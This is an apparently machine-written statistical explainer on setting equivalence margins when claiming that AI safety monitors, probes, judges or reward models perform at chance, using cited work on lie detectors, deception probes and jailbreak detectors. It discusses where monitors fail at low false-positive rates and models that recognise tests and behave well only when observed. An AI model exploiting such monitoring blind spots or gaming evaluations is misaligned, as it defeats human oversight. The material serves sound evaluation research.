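# Choosing an equivalence margin for the claim that a safety classifier performs at chance

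## What does it mean for a safety classifier to perform at chance?

A safety classifier is any system that scores an AI model's outputs for a safety purpose. Monitors read a model's outputs or actions and raise alarms. Probes are small classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activations. Judges are usually language models instructed to grade what another model wrote. Reward models are also safety classifiers in this sense, and they score outputs so that developers can train or select another model towards high scores. Each of these systems scores two classes of output, such as deceptive and honest answers, and its separability is how well its scores distinguish the two. A classifier performs at chance when it has no separability, so knowing an output's score doesn't help to guess its class.

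Most studies try to show that a classifier beats chance, but sometimes a researcher wants to show that it performs at chance. No finite sample can show that separability is exactly zero, so this claim needs an equivalence margin, which is the largest departure from chance that will still be treated as chance performance. Without a margin, "near chance" can cover a wide range of scores. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes four lie detectors as "near chance" on spontaneous deception when they score 0.53, 0.54, 0.61 and 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

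### The metrics

By convention, bad outputs are called positives and harmless outputs negatives. Suppose a monitor gives four bad outputs the scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, and five harmless outputs the scores 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. It flags any output that scores above a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.6, it flags two of the four bad outputs, a detection rate (also called the true-positive rate or recall) of 50%, and one of the five harmless outputs, a false-positive rate of 20%.

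Balanced accuracy is the mean of the detection rate and the share of negatives the classifier correctly leaves unflagged, here (50% + 80%) / 2 = 65%. A monitor that flags everything, flags nothing, or flags at random gets 50% on average, whatever the mix of classes. Plain accuracy depends on the mix. If one output in a hundred is bad, a monitor that flags nothing is 99% accurate. *Did you lie?* (2026) uses balanced accuracy to compare lie detectors.

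The detection rate and the false-positive rate both change with the threshold. Lowering the monitor's threshold to 0.35 raises the detection rate to 75% and the false-positive rate to 40%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate over all thresholds. A classifier at chance flags bad outputs no more often than harmless ones, so its curve lies along the diagonal.

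The area under that curve, the AUROC, has a simple reading. It is the probability that a randomly drawn positive scores above a randomly drawn negative, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(S₊ > S₋) + ½ Pr(S₊ = S₋)

One can estimate the AUROC by counting pairs, a method that *powerROC* (Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen, 2025) explains for medical prediction models. The invented monitor offers 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one bad and one harmless output. The bad output scores higher in 14 of them and ties in one. Counting the tie as half, the AUROC is 14.5 / 20 = 0.725. Chance is 0.5. A value of 0.3 is as far from chance as 0.7, because reversing the scores turns one into the other.

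AUROC needs no threshold, which is why *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses it as the main measure of lie detection. The paper also acknowledges that a lie detector in real use needs a strict limit on false positives, since false alarms penalise honest behaviour. The last of the common metrics is therefore the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. If the operator of the invented monitor tolerates at most 20% false positives, the best available detection rate is 50%, compared with 20% for a classifier at chance.

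*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) fixes the false-positive rate at 1%, so a classifier at chance would also detect 1% of positives. Measuring this takes at least 100 negatives, because in a smaller set a single false positive exceeds the limit. On deceptive text unlike its training data, one of the paper's probes had an AUROC of 0.571 and detected 2.3% of the deception at that limit. Another had an AUROC of 0.679 and detected 1.8%. The difference in detection may well be noise, but the probe with the clearly better AUROC showed no advantage at the false-positive rate an operator would use. A margin on one metric therefore cannot be applied to another without a conversion.

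The separation, written d′, also helps with such conversions. It is the distance between the two classes' mean scores, measured in standard deviations, and is 0 at chance. If bad outputs average 0.6, harmless ones average 0.5, and the scores in each class have a standard deviation of 0.2, then d′ is 0.5.

### What people use the claim for

Researchers make at-chance claims for at least three purposes, and the price of a wrong verdict differs between them.

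One reason to claim that a classifier performs at chance is to show that a monitor or probe fails. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious inputs exceed 98% accuracy on data like their training data but lose between 15 and 99 percentage points on other data. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computation of eight open-weight models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers separated altered runs from unaltered ones with an AUROC of about 0.5007, and Ferrara concludes that oversight schemes that rely on a model's self-reports need to be checked against other evidence. If a monitor is wrongly judged to fail, developers discard a working signal and miss bad outputs it would have caught.

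The second purpose is to show that test material cannot be distinguished from real material. Here the classifier is often the model under test. Capable models can recognise a test, which weakens the conclusions of a safety evaluation. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. They show an instance of the target model two transcripts, one from a simulated audit and one from real deployment, and ask it which is more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairings in which the model picks the audit, and it would be 50% if audits were indistinguishable from deployment. When the target was Claude Sonnet 4.6, ordinary audits won 10% of pairings. The paper's method of refining each simulated action raised this to 26%, which is still far from chance.

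*WitnessGym* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, comes much closer. It tested whether two language-model judges could tell bugs planted in code from historical ones. The judges were right in 51.64% and 52.14% of paired comparisons, with intervals inside the margin of 0.45 to 0.55.

A wrong verdict on an alignment test is probably the most dangerous of the three. The evaluators treat the model's good behavior in the test as evidence of how it will behave in deployment, even though the model could tell the two apart and may have behaved well only because it was being observed.

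For reward models, the question is whether the scores favour one class of text over another, even if neither class is "bad". *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), for example, compares the scores of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models have a slight but statistically significant preference for text from the base model they were built on. A slight preference can matter because developers use the scores to pick the best of several candidate responses or as the reward signal in training (*BiasReducer*, 2026). If someone wrongly concludes that the preference is absent, it will bias every such choice and training step. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a possible result, in which models trained on unstable reward models optimise a proxy and drift away from what people prefer.

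### Why a non-significant result proves nothing

The usual significance test takes "AUROC = 0.5" as its null hypothesis and measures how surprising the data would be if that were true. If the p-value is below a threshold, by custom 0.05, the researcher rejects chance. A large p-value does not show that the classifier performs at chance. According to *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), it is only an absence of evidence against the null hypothesis.

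With a small sample, a test can easily fail to reject chance even when the classifier performs better than chance. Suppose the sample has three bad outputs and three harmless ones. If the classifier is at chance, the 20 possible orderings of the two classes by score are equally likely, so even perfect separation has a two-sided p-value of 0.10, and no result can reject chance at the 0.05 level. With 25 outputs in each class, rejection becomes possible, but the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.08, and the test does not reject chance for any observed value from 0.34 to 0.66. It would fail to reject chance nearly four times in five for a classifier with a true AUROC of 0.60. If failing to reject chance were enough to show at-chance performance, researchers could make that conclusion more likely by collecting less data.

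Large samples cause the opposite problem. With 50,000 outputs in each class, an observed AUROC of 0.505 gives a p-value of about 0.006, so the test rejects chance even though the classifier ranks only 101 of every 200 pairs correctly. Ferrara had more than 11,000 paired trials and declined to test against 0.5 because, at that size, an effect far too small to matter can still exclude chance. In both cases the result depends on how much data the researcher had, which has no bearing on whether the classifier is useful.

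### Two one-sided tests

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The null hypothesis is that the classifier departs from chance by at least the margin, and the researcher needs evidence to reject it. The method comes from pharmacology, where the maker of a generic drug has to show that the body absorbs the generic much as it absorbs the original. Donald Schuirmann set out the standard procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), in 1987. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) is a primer that brought it to psychologists.

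The true AUROC is θ, the observed AUROC is θ̂, its standard error is SE, and the margin is δ. The following procedure uses the normal approximation at the 5% level.

1. State two null hypotheses. The lower one is θ ≤ 0.5 − δ: the classifier is usefully wrong. The upper one is θ ≥ 0.5 + δ: it is usefully right.
2. Test the lower one with z₁ = (θ̂ − (0.5 − δ)) / SE, and reject it if z₁ is above 1.645.
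3. Test the upper one with z₂ = (θ̂ − (0.5 + δ)) / SE, and reject it if z₂ is below −1.645.
4. Declare equivalence to chance only if both tests reject. The larger of the two p-values is the p-value of the whole procedure.

The first test rejects exactly when the lower end of the ordinary 90% confidence interval, θ̂ − 1.645 SE, lies above 0.5 − δ. The second rejects exactly when the upper end, θ̂ + 1.645 SE, lies below 0.5 + δ. So we declare equivalence under TOST at the 5% level if and only if the whole 90% interval lies between 0.5 − δ and 0.5 + δ. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, prove the general version for differences between two training methods.

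Using a 90% interval instead of the customary 95% still keeps the risk of falsely declaring chance performance at about 5%, because the true AUROC cannot be both above the upper limit and below the lower one. Krishnamachari recommends a 95% interval for the same purpose, which amounts to running each test at 2.5%.

In an invented example, a probe scores 1,000 deceptive and 1,000 honest answers with an AUROC of 0.512. With equal classes, no ties and independent outputs, the variance formula that Grolleau and colleagues give reduces near chance to a standard error of about 0.577 / √N, where N is the total number of outputs. The standard error here is 0.0129, and the 90% interval runs from 0.491 to 0.533. With a margin of ± 0.05, the interval falls within the limits of 0.45 and 0.55, so the probe is equivalent to chance (larger p-value 0.002). With a margin of ± 0.03, the same interval extends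 0.003 above the upper limit of 0.53, so the data do not establish equivalence (larger p-value 0.08).

Failing the equivalence test at a margin of ±0.03 leaves open whether the probe works, and more data might settle it. In the table, the observed AUROC stays at 0.512 and only the number of outputs changes.

| Outputs per class | 90% interval | Significantly different from 0.5 (two-sided, 5%)? | Equivalent at ± 0.05? | Equivalent at ± 0.03? |
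|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.376 to 0.648 | No | No | No |
| 1,000 | 0.491 to 0.533 | No | Yes | No |
| 5,000 | 0.503 to 0.521 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, the probe almost certainly has some separability, but the amount is below the margin. These two findings don't contradict each other. Lakens lists this combination as one of four possible outcomes of running both kinds of test. The others are equivalence without a significant difference, a significant difference without equivalence (the hoped-for result for a working classifier), and the undetermined result in the first row.

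A narrower margin therefore requires more data. If a probe is exactly at chance, it needs about 570 outputs per class for an 80% probability of passing at ± 0.05, and about 1,590 at ± 0.03. Knopov and Shvai describe a study that tried to certify two training methods as equivalent at a margin of 0.01, with two training runs per method. The methods' AUROCs were within 0.006 of each other, but the test failed, with a p-value of 0.33. Knopov and Shvai calculate that the design had roughly a 3% chance of succeeding, and that an 80% chance would have required 12 runs per method even if the methods were truly identical.

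### The smallest effect size of interest

The conclusion depends on δ, which the test does not determine. Researchers usually justify δ as the smallest effect size of interest, meaning the smallest effect that would matter for a stated purpose. This idea is older than TOST, and the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* traces it to Hodges and Lehmann, who in 1954 proposed testing whether two means differ by more than "the smallest difference of practical interest".

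For a monitor, the margin would be the lowest separability at which someone would still want to run it. For test material, it is the smallest difference a model could act on. For a reward model, it is the weakest preference that would visibly change what training or selection produces. These margins need not be equal.

For fields where nobody can say which effects matter, Lakens suggests a fallback of setting the margin at the smallest effect that the study has the resources to detect reliably. This makes the claim testable, but the margin then depends on the researcher's budget, so a poorly funded study gets a wider one. Krishnamachari asks for a margin based on a substantive criterion, such as a service agreement or a known noise floor, and considers that easier to defend than a round number.

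## What does a margin on one metric allow on the others?

"Within 0.05 of chance" is a different claim on each metric. An AUROC of 0.55, a balanced accuracy of 0.55, and a detection rate of 6% at a false-positive rate of 1% are all 0.05 above chance. But under the simplest model of how scores behave, a classifier with that detection rate has an AUROC of about 0.71, which few people would call chance.

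Any conversion between the metrics depends on an assumption about the shape of the ROC curve. Under a weaker assumption, a margin on one metric puts looser limits on the others. The conversions below apply to the metrics' true values, and estimates from a finite sample will also have sampling error.

### The equal-variance Gaussian model

In this model, the scores of both classes are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. If the scores are rescaled so that negatives have mean 0, positives have mean d′, and both have standard deviation 1, each metric depends only on d′. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

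1. **AUROC.** Draw one positive and one negative and subtract the negative's score from the positive's. The difference is normal with mean d′ and variance 2, so the positive wins with probability AUROC = Φ(d′/√2).
2. **Best balanced accuracy.** The best threshold lies halfway between the two means, at d′/2. The detection rate there is Φ(d′/2), and so is the share of negatives left unflagged. Their mean is therefore also Φ(d′/2).
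3. **Detection rate at false-positive rate f.** The threshold z is the point with a share f of the negatives above it, which is 2.326 for 1% and 1.645 for 5%. Positives exceed it with probability Φ(d′ − z).

Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, give the ROC curve and AUROC for a more general version in which the two standard deviations can differ. They also note that stretching or squeezing the scores doesn't change the ROC curve as long as their order stays the same. So the raw scores don't have to look normal, as long as some order-preserving rescaling would make both classes normal with equal spread.

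| AUROC | d′ | Best balanced accuracy | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at 5% | Detection at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.035 | 0.507 | 1.1% | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| 0.52 | 0.071 | 0.514 | 1.2% | 5.8% | 11.3% |
| 0.55 | 0.178 | 0.535 | 1.6% | 7.1% | 13.5% |
| 0.60 | 0.358 | 0.571 | 2.5% | 9.9% | 17.8% |

Near chance, AUROC and best balanced accuracy rise almost linearly with d′. AUROC exceeds 0.5 by about 0.28 d′ and best balanced accuracy by about 0.20 d′, so a margin of 0.05 on AUROC corresponds to about 0.035 on balanced accuracy. Keeping ±0.05 when switching from AUROC to balanced accuracy therefore loosens the claim, since a best balanced accuracy of 0.55 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.571. Applying the same margin to the detection rate at 1% false positives loosens it much more. A classifier needs a d′ of 0.77 to detect 6%, which is 0.05 above chance, and that is more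 than four times the d′ that corresponds to an AUROC of 0.55.

If the model were right, a margin of ±0.05 on AUROC would reassure anyone who cares about low false-positive rates. At the margin's upper limit, an AUROC of 0.55, the classifier would catch 16 of every 1,000 bad outputs while flagging 10 of every 1,000 harmless ones.

Some real scores fit the model. *Automated Perceptually-Motivated Assessment of Photographic Consistency in Paired Clinical Photographs* (Lin, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a score that distinguishes matched from mismatched pairs of photographs with a d′ of 2.15. The formula predicts an AUROC of 0.936, and the measured value was 0.928. But agreement on the AUROC is a weak test of the ROC curve's shape, because curves of very different shapes can have the same area. Garland and Berger call the AUROC "lossy" for this reason in *ROC Analysis for Evaluating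 Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026).

### If the ROC curve is concave

One can replace the assumption of normal distributions with the much weaker one that the ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right. Gneiting and Vogel prove that the curve is concave exactly when a higher score never means a lower probability that the output is bad.

The concavity of the ROC curve limits how high the detection rate can be for a given AUROC. Suppose the curve passes through a point with false-positive rate f and detection rate t.

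1. A concave curve lies on or above the straight lines from (0, 0) to (f, t) and from (f, t) to (1, 1).
2. Together with the diagonal, these two lines form a triangle. Its area is (t − f)/2.
3. The area between the curve and the diagonal is AUROC − 0.5, and the triangle fits inside it. So (t − f)/2 ≤ AUROC − 0.5.
4. Rearranged, t ≤ f + 2(AUROC − 0.5).

With an AUROC of 0.55, the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate can be as high as 11%. Under the Gaussian model, it is 1.6%.

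A simple detector comes very close to this limit. Suppose 10% of the positives score above every negative, and the other 90% have scores distributed exactly like the negatives'. A random positive outscores a random negative with probability 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. At 1% false positives, the detector catches the top-scoring 10% of positives and 1% of the rest, or 10.9%. At 0.1% false positives, it catches 10.1%, whereas the Gaussian model predicts 0.18%.

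A monitor could easily behave like this. It might detect one kind of attack, which makes up a tenth of all attacks, and perform at chance on every other kind. Its AUROC would be the same as that of a monitor with a faint, useless signal on every kind of attack. But an operator who can tolerate very few false alarms would want to keep the first monitor, since it catches a tenth of the attacks while raising almost none.

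A classifier that only answers yes or no, as many language-model judges do, can reach the limit exactly. If it flags 11% of positives and 1% of negatives, its AUROC is (1 + 0.11 − 0.01)/2 = 0.55. Its balanced accuracy is also 0.55, and the two metrics are equal for every yes-or-no classifier. If a classifier gives graded scores and its ROC curve is concave, its best balanced accuracy can't exceed its AUROC, which follows from the fourth step.

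### If the ROC curve is not concave

Concavity is also an assumption. Gneiting and Vogel show that any non-decreasing curve from the bottom left corner to the top right can be an ROC curve. Without concavity, an AUROC near 0.5 guarantees very little about the other metrics.

The standard counterexample comes from drug discovery, where chemists use a program to rank thousands of compounds and test only the few at the top. Truchon and Bayly (2007), in *Evaluating Virtual Screening Methods*, compared a program that ranks half of the active compounds at the very top and half at the very bottom with one that scatters them evenly through the list. Both have an AUROC of 0.5, but only the first is useful to the chemist. Zhao, Hevener and colleagues (2009) explain in *A statistical framework to evaluate virtual screening* that the AUROC amounts to an average of the active compounds' ranks, so those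 ranked late cancel out those ranked early.

Suppose a monitor scores half of the bad outputs above all harmless ones and the other half below all harmless ones. Its AUROC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is chance. With a threshold just above the highest harmless score, it catches half of the bad outputs with no false alarms, so its balanced accuracy is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. Given enough data, this monitor would pass a test for equivalence to chance on AUROC at any margin.

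This is also the worst case for an AUROC of 0.5 and no false positives. An ROC curve that passes through (f, t) can't drop below t to the right of that point, so the area under it is at least t(1 − f). The detection rate t is therefore at most AUROC/(1 − f). For an AUROC of 0.55 and 1% false positives, the limit is 55.6%.

Truchon and Bayly also considered a program that ranks every active compound in the middle of the list. Its AUROC is again 0.5. A threshold just below the middle catches all the active compounds and half of the inactive ones, so the best balanced accuracy is 0.75, as for the monitor above. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the program detects none of the active compounds. The best balanced accuracy can show separability that isn't apparent from the AUROC, but not whether the separability occurs at an acceptable false-positive rate.

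A difference in spread between the classes is enough to make the metrics diverge, even if no real monitor scores its positives in two separate clumps, as in these extreme examples. Suppose both classes have normal scores with the same mean, but the positives have twice the standard deviation of the negatives. The AUROC is exactly 0.5 by symmetry, yet the detection rate at 1% false positives is Φ(−2.326/2), or 12%, and the best balanced accuracy is 0.58. If the positives' standard deviation is only a quarter larger, detection at 1% false positives is still 3.1%, about twice what the equal-variance model gives for an AUROC of 0.55. Bad outputs might well vary more than harmless ones, if only because an output can be bad in many ways.

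A non-concave curve also means that someone could use the scores better. Gneiting and Vogel repair the scores by merging neighbouring bands until no band has a smaller share of positives than a band below it. The curve for the repaired scores is the concave hull of the original curve, which is the lowest concave curve that lies on or above it. For the monitor with two clumps, the hull has an AUROC of 0.75, so a margin on the hull's AUROC would have exposed this monitor.

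The drawback is that observed ROC curves are jagged and typically not concave. Taking the hull of such a curve adds area, so even a classifier exactly at chance will almost always get a hull AUROC above 0.5. A researcher who sets the margin on hull AUROC has to correct for this bias, for example by shuffling the labels many times and recomputing the hull each time.

### What a margin on balanced accuracy guarantees

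Balanced accuracy at any threshold equals 0.5 plus half the gap between the detection rate and the false-positive rate. If the best balanced accuracy over all thresholds is at most 0.55, the gap is at most 0.10 at every threshold. The detection rate then can't exceed 11% at 1% false positives or 15% at 5%, whatever the shape of the ROC curve.

The margin also limits the AUROC. The ROC curve lies below the line f + 0.10 until that line reaches 1 at f = 0.90, and it can't rise above 1 after that. The area under these two bounds is 0.495 + 0.10, so the AUROC is at most 0.595.

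The same argument appears in the debate on whether software can recognise AI-written text. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, start from the total variation distance (TV) between two distributions of text. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of texts. A detector with a threshold picks out one such set, namely the texts it flags, so its detection rate exceeds its false-positive rate by at most TV. Integrating over all false-positive rates gives their theorem, which holds for any two distributions and any detector:

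AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

Sadasivan and colleagues also construct a pair of distributions and a detector that reach the bound, so nobody can tighten it without further assumptions. The AUROC can be at most 0.549 when the TV is 0.05, 0.595 when it is 0.10, and 0.68 when it is 0.20.

A small TV between the two classes of output means that no classifier can separate them well, but if the largest gap is small, we know only that this classifier does badly with a single threshold. The monitor with two clumps has a largest gap of 0.5, but the TV between its two sets of scores is 1, because a rule that flagged both very high and very low scores would separate the classes perfectly. When the curve is concave, the largest gap equals the TV between the scores.

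The theorem also gives a lower bound on the largest gap for a given AUROC. Its proof uses only the limit on the gap, so the largest gap can replace TV. An AUROC of 0.55 then implies a gap of at least 0.051 somewhere on the curve and a best balanced accuracy of at least 0.526.

This argument assumes that balanced accuracy is measured at the best threshold. Many studies instead report it at one fixed threshold, often a score of 0.5, and a balanced accuracy near 0.5 may then only mean that the threshold is in the wrong place. A classifier whose scores separate the two classes perfectly still has a balanced accuracy of 0.5 if its threshold is so high that it flags nothing.

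*REALIS* (2026), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, provides a real example. At a fixed threshold, the detector LASTED flags 12% of the generated images in one part of the dataset and less than 0.05% of real ones, so its balanced accuracy is about 0.56. Its AUROC on the same part is 0.81, which implies that some other threshold would give a balanced accuracy of at least 0.69.

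Balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold can be near 0.5 while the AUROC is high, even if the ROC curve is concave. Suppose the bad outputs' scores are distributed like those of the top-scoring sixth of harmless outputs. At a 1% false positive rate, the monitor detects 6% of bad outputs and has a balanced accuracy of 0.525. If the operator lowers the threshold to flag the whole sixth, the monitor catches every bad output and reaches its best balanced accuracy, 0.917, which is also the AUROC. Moving the fixed threshold to the middle only partly helps. If exactly half of each class scores above it, balanced accuracy is 0.5, but the AUROC can still be as high as 0.75 when the curve isn't concave.

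A researcher who picks the best threshold on the test data will overfit. For a classifier exactly at chance, the observed best balanced accuracy averages about 0.54 with 100 outputs per class and about 0.514 with 1,000. An ordinary confidence interval for the balanced accuracy at the chosen threshold doesn't account for this selection, and it will often extend beyond the margin even for a classifier at chance.

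Each row of the next table gives the highest value that one metric could take when the true value of another is 0.05 above chance.

| True value | Other metric | Equal-variance Gaussian | Any concave curve | Any curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC 0.55 | Best balanced accuracy | 0.535 | 0.55 | 0.775 |
| AUROC 0.55 | Detection at 1% false positives | 1.6% | 11% | 55.6% |
| Best balanced accuracy 0.55 | AUROC | 0.571 | 0.595 | 0.595 |
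| Best balanced accuracy 0.55 | Detection at 1% false positives | 1.9% | 11% | 11% |
| Detection 6% at 1% false positives | AUROC | 0.707 | 0.917 | 0.991 |
| Detection 6% at 1% false positives | Best balanced accuracy | 0.650 | 0.917 | 0.995 |

Of the three margins, only the one on the best balanced accuracy gives guarantees that hold without any assumption about the curve. A margin on detection at 1% false positives guarantees almost nothing about the rest of the curve. That may be acceptable for a monitor that would only run at that rate, but not for test material, because a model could exploit a difference at any threshold.

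### How real detectors depart from the Gaussian shape

Most of the evidence on the shape of real curves concerns detectors far above chance. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model do what its developers trained it to refuse. They tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals, across four open-weight chat models and twelve families of jailbreak, and set the thresholds on prompts from real users.

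One family of attacks, SAA, appends an adversarial suffix to a harmful request. On Llama-3, a detector called MTK ranked SAA prompts above harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.918. Its threshold was meant to give 5% false positives and in practice gave 3.2%. At that threshold, it caught one SAA prompt in 500. Tehabsim and colleagues compared several such cases with an equal-variance Gaussian model of the same AUROC and found that the model predicted far more detections. For MTK on SAA, the formula above predicts 55% detection at a 3.2% false positive rate.

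On Llama-2, the same detector caught 11.4% of SAA prompts at a 5.4% false positive rate and all of them at 7.6%. The SAA scores were evidently in a narrow band just below the first threshold. Balanced accuracy was 0.53 at the first threshold and 0.96 at the second, so a study using only the first could have reported a near-perfect detector as equivalent to chance with a margin of ±0.05.

The problem wasn't confined to MTK or SAA. Of the 16 detector-model combinations, 11 had at least one sizeable family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a detection rate below 20% at the nominal 5% rate. Nine still did when Tehabsim and colleagues excluded SAA.

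A deception probe in *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar pattern. The researchers put AI agents under pressure during everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and checked whether the agents' reports to the user matched what they had done. They then replayed the transcripts through an open-weight model and trained probes on its activations. The probe for falsification (explicit false claims) had an AUROC of 0.979 but detected only 18.9% of the falsifying runs at a 1% false positive rate.

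| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate | Observed detection | Gaussian prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK on Llama-3, SAA prompts | 0.918 | 3.2% | 0.2% | 55% |
| MTK on Llama-2, SAA prompts | 0.942 | 5.4% | 11.4% | 73% |
| MTK on Llama-2, SAA prompts | 0.942 | 7.6% | 100% | 79% |
| AgentDecept falsification probe | 0.979 | 1% | 18.9% | 71% |
| AgentDecept falsification probe | 0.979 | 2% | 56.8% | 79% |
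| AgentDecept falsification probe | 0.979 | 5% | 100% | 89% |

The comparison for the probe is only indicative. Its 18.9% detection rate represents seven of 37 falsifying runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 34%. Zhang and colleagues also counted detections per run but false positives per turn. Each run has many turns that could raise a false alarm, so the detection rate would probably be lower at 1% false positives per run. Neither problem looks large enough to explain the gap between 19% and 71%.

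*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a milder case with monitors that read the activations of AI agents. The AUROC was higher on one test set than on another (0.957 against 0.935), but the detection rate under a 5% limit on false positives was lower (64% against 72%). Both detection rates fell short of the 80% that the study had required in advance.

These are all strong detectors, and neither the size nor the direction of the Gaussian model's errors on them carries over to weak ones. The strong detectors mostly caught less at low false-positive rates than the model predicts. A classifier with an AUROC of 0.55 can't fall far below the prediction, which is only 1.6% of bad outputs caught at a 1% false-positive rate, but it could catch far more. With weak detectors too, the bad outputs are often a mixture of kinds, and a classifier may treat each kind quite differently.

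Tehabsim and colleagues included a weak detector of this sort, windowed perplexity, as a baseline. It measures how improbable a stretch of text is according to a language model. Fluent jailbreaks have normal perplexity, but SAA suffixes don't, and on three of the four models the baseline caught every SAA prompt at the nominal 1% rate. Its AUROC, averaged over the twelve families, was between 0.521 and 0.595. The average AUROC and average detection rate equal those for a mixture with equal shares of each family, so the formulas apply directly.

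| Windowed perplexity on | Mean AUROC | False-positive rate | Observed mean detection | Gaussian prediction | Limit for a concave curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.574 | 0.6% | 17.1% | 1.2% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.595 | 1.0% | 16.0% | 2.3% | 20.0% |
| Mistral | 0.588 | 0.4% | 12.3% | 1.0% | 18.0% |
| Vicuna | 0.521 | 1.6% | 8.5% | 1.9% | 5.8% |

On every language model, the detector caught at least four times as many jailbreaks as the Gaussian model predicts, although its AUROC on Vicuna was well within 0.05 of chance. The detection rates on Llama-2 and Vicuna also exceed the limit for concave ROC curves, which suggests that the detector ranked some jailbreak families below harmless prompts. This last piece of evidence is weaker because the excess is small and each false-positive rate comes from only 500 prompts.

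One weak detector can't show how common this shape is. For the two weak deception probes described earlier, the Gaussian model predicts 1.9% and 4.8% detection at 1% false positives, and the observed rates were 2.3% and 1.8%. Neither probe was unexpectedly good at low false-positive rates, but nobody could have known that from the AUROC.

A researcher who wants to claim that a monitor is useless at 1% false positives does better to measure detection there than to infer it from the AUROC. Suppose the claim is that the monitor detects no more than 2% of positives. Inferring this from the AUROC requires a concave ROC curve and an AUROC of at most 0.505. A classifier exactly at chance needs about 57,000 outputs per class to have an 80% probability of passing an equivalence test at ±0.005. Testing the claim directly takes about 1,000 positives once the threshold is set, and 10,000 negatives would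 be enough to estimate the false-positive rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points.

The negatives have to resemble those the monitor will process in use. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for 5% false positives on curated instructions, MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users.

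## How little must a monitor or probe detect to be useless in operation?

A monitor is useless in operation if running it does no more good than leaving it off. Whether it does depends on how common bad outputs are, how much good it does to catch one, and how much harm a false alarm does, none of which AUROC measures. These quantities determine the detection rate above which the monitor is worth running, and that rate can be used to justify the equivalence margin.

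### The break-even ratio

Suppose a monitor screens outputs one at a time, and a person reviews every output it flags. The base rate p is the share of bad outputs among all those screened, t is the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. A catch is worth B, which is the harm averted minus the cost of the review. Reviewing a harmless output costs C, and running the monitor costs K per output, flagged or not. The expected benefit per output is

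p·t·B − (1 − p)·f·C − K

If the running cost is negligible, the benefit is positive when

t / f > ((1 − p) / p) × (C / B)

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. Kerr (2021), in *Target Performance for Early Phase Biomarker Research*, derives the same condition for medical tests and suggests estimating C/B, without assigning values to C and B separately, by asking how many healthy people one would be willing to work up to find one sick person. In one of Kerr's examples, a panel accepts 250 extra work-ups per breast cancer found, and 0.15% of the women screened have the disease. The break-even ratio is then 2.66, so a test with 5% false positives has to detect more than 13% of the cancers to be useful.

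The same steps work for a monitor.

1. One output in 1,000 is bad, so there are 999 harmless outputs for every bad one.
2. A catch is worth 200 reviews, so C/B is 1/200.
3. The break-even ratio is 999/200, or about 5.
4. If the monitor flags 1% of harmless outputs, it breaks even at a detection rate of about 5%.

In a million outputs, such a monitor would catch 50 of the 1,000 bad ones and flag 9,990 harmless ones. Catching those 50 is worth doing about 10,000 reviews, and the false alarms require about that many. A monitor that misses 95% of bad outputs therefore roughly breaks even, and one that misses 96% isn't worth running.

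Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin (2006) introduced in *Decision curve analysis*, uses the same calculation in other units. It starts from the threshold probability, the lowest probability of disease at which a patient would want treatment. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the formula as

net benefit = t·p − f·(1 − p)·w

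where w is the odds at the threshold probability. This is the expected benefit above divided by B, without the running cost, and w is C/B. In the worked example, w is 1/200 and the threshold probability is 1/201, so a review is worthwhile if the output has at least a 0.5% chance of being bad. A randomly chosen output has a 0.1% chance. The monitor has to raise the odds about fivefold among the outputs it flags, and the factor by which it raises them is t/f.

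Vickers and colleagues also show how to include the running cost, which they call test harm. They ask how many patients one would put through a perfect test to find one true case, and subtract the reciprocal of that number from the net benefit. In the notation used here, test harm is K/B.

The break-even ratio can be very high. In Kerr's example of ovarian cancer, 25 women in 100,000 have the disease, every positive test leads to surgery, and doctors accept nine unnecessary operations per cancer found. The break-even ratio is then 444, so a test with more than 0.23% false positives can't be worthwhile even if it detects every cancer. If an ultrasound scan checks each positive result before surgery, the ratio for the first test falls to 10.6, assuming that the two tests err independently, which Kerr calls a big assumption. A monitor's break-even ratio likewise depends on what happens after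 an alarm. A probe can be useful with a much lower ratio if a language model checks its alarms first than if they go straight to a person.

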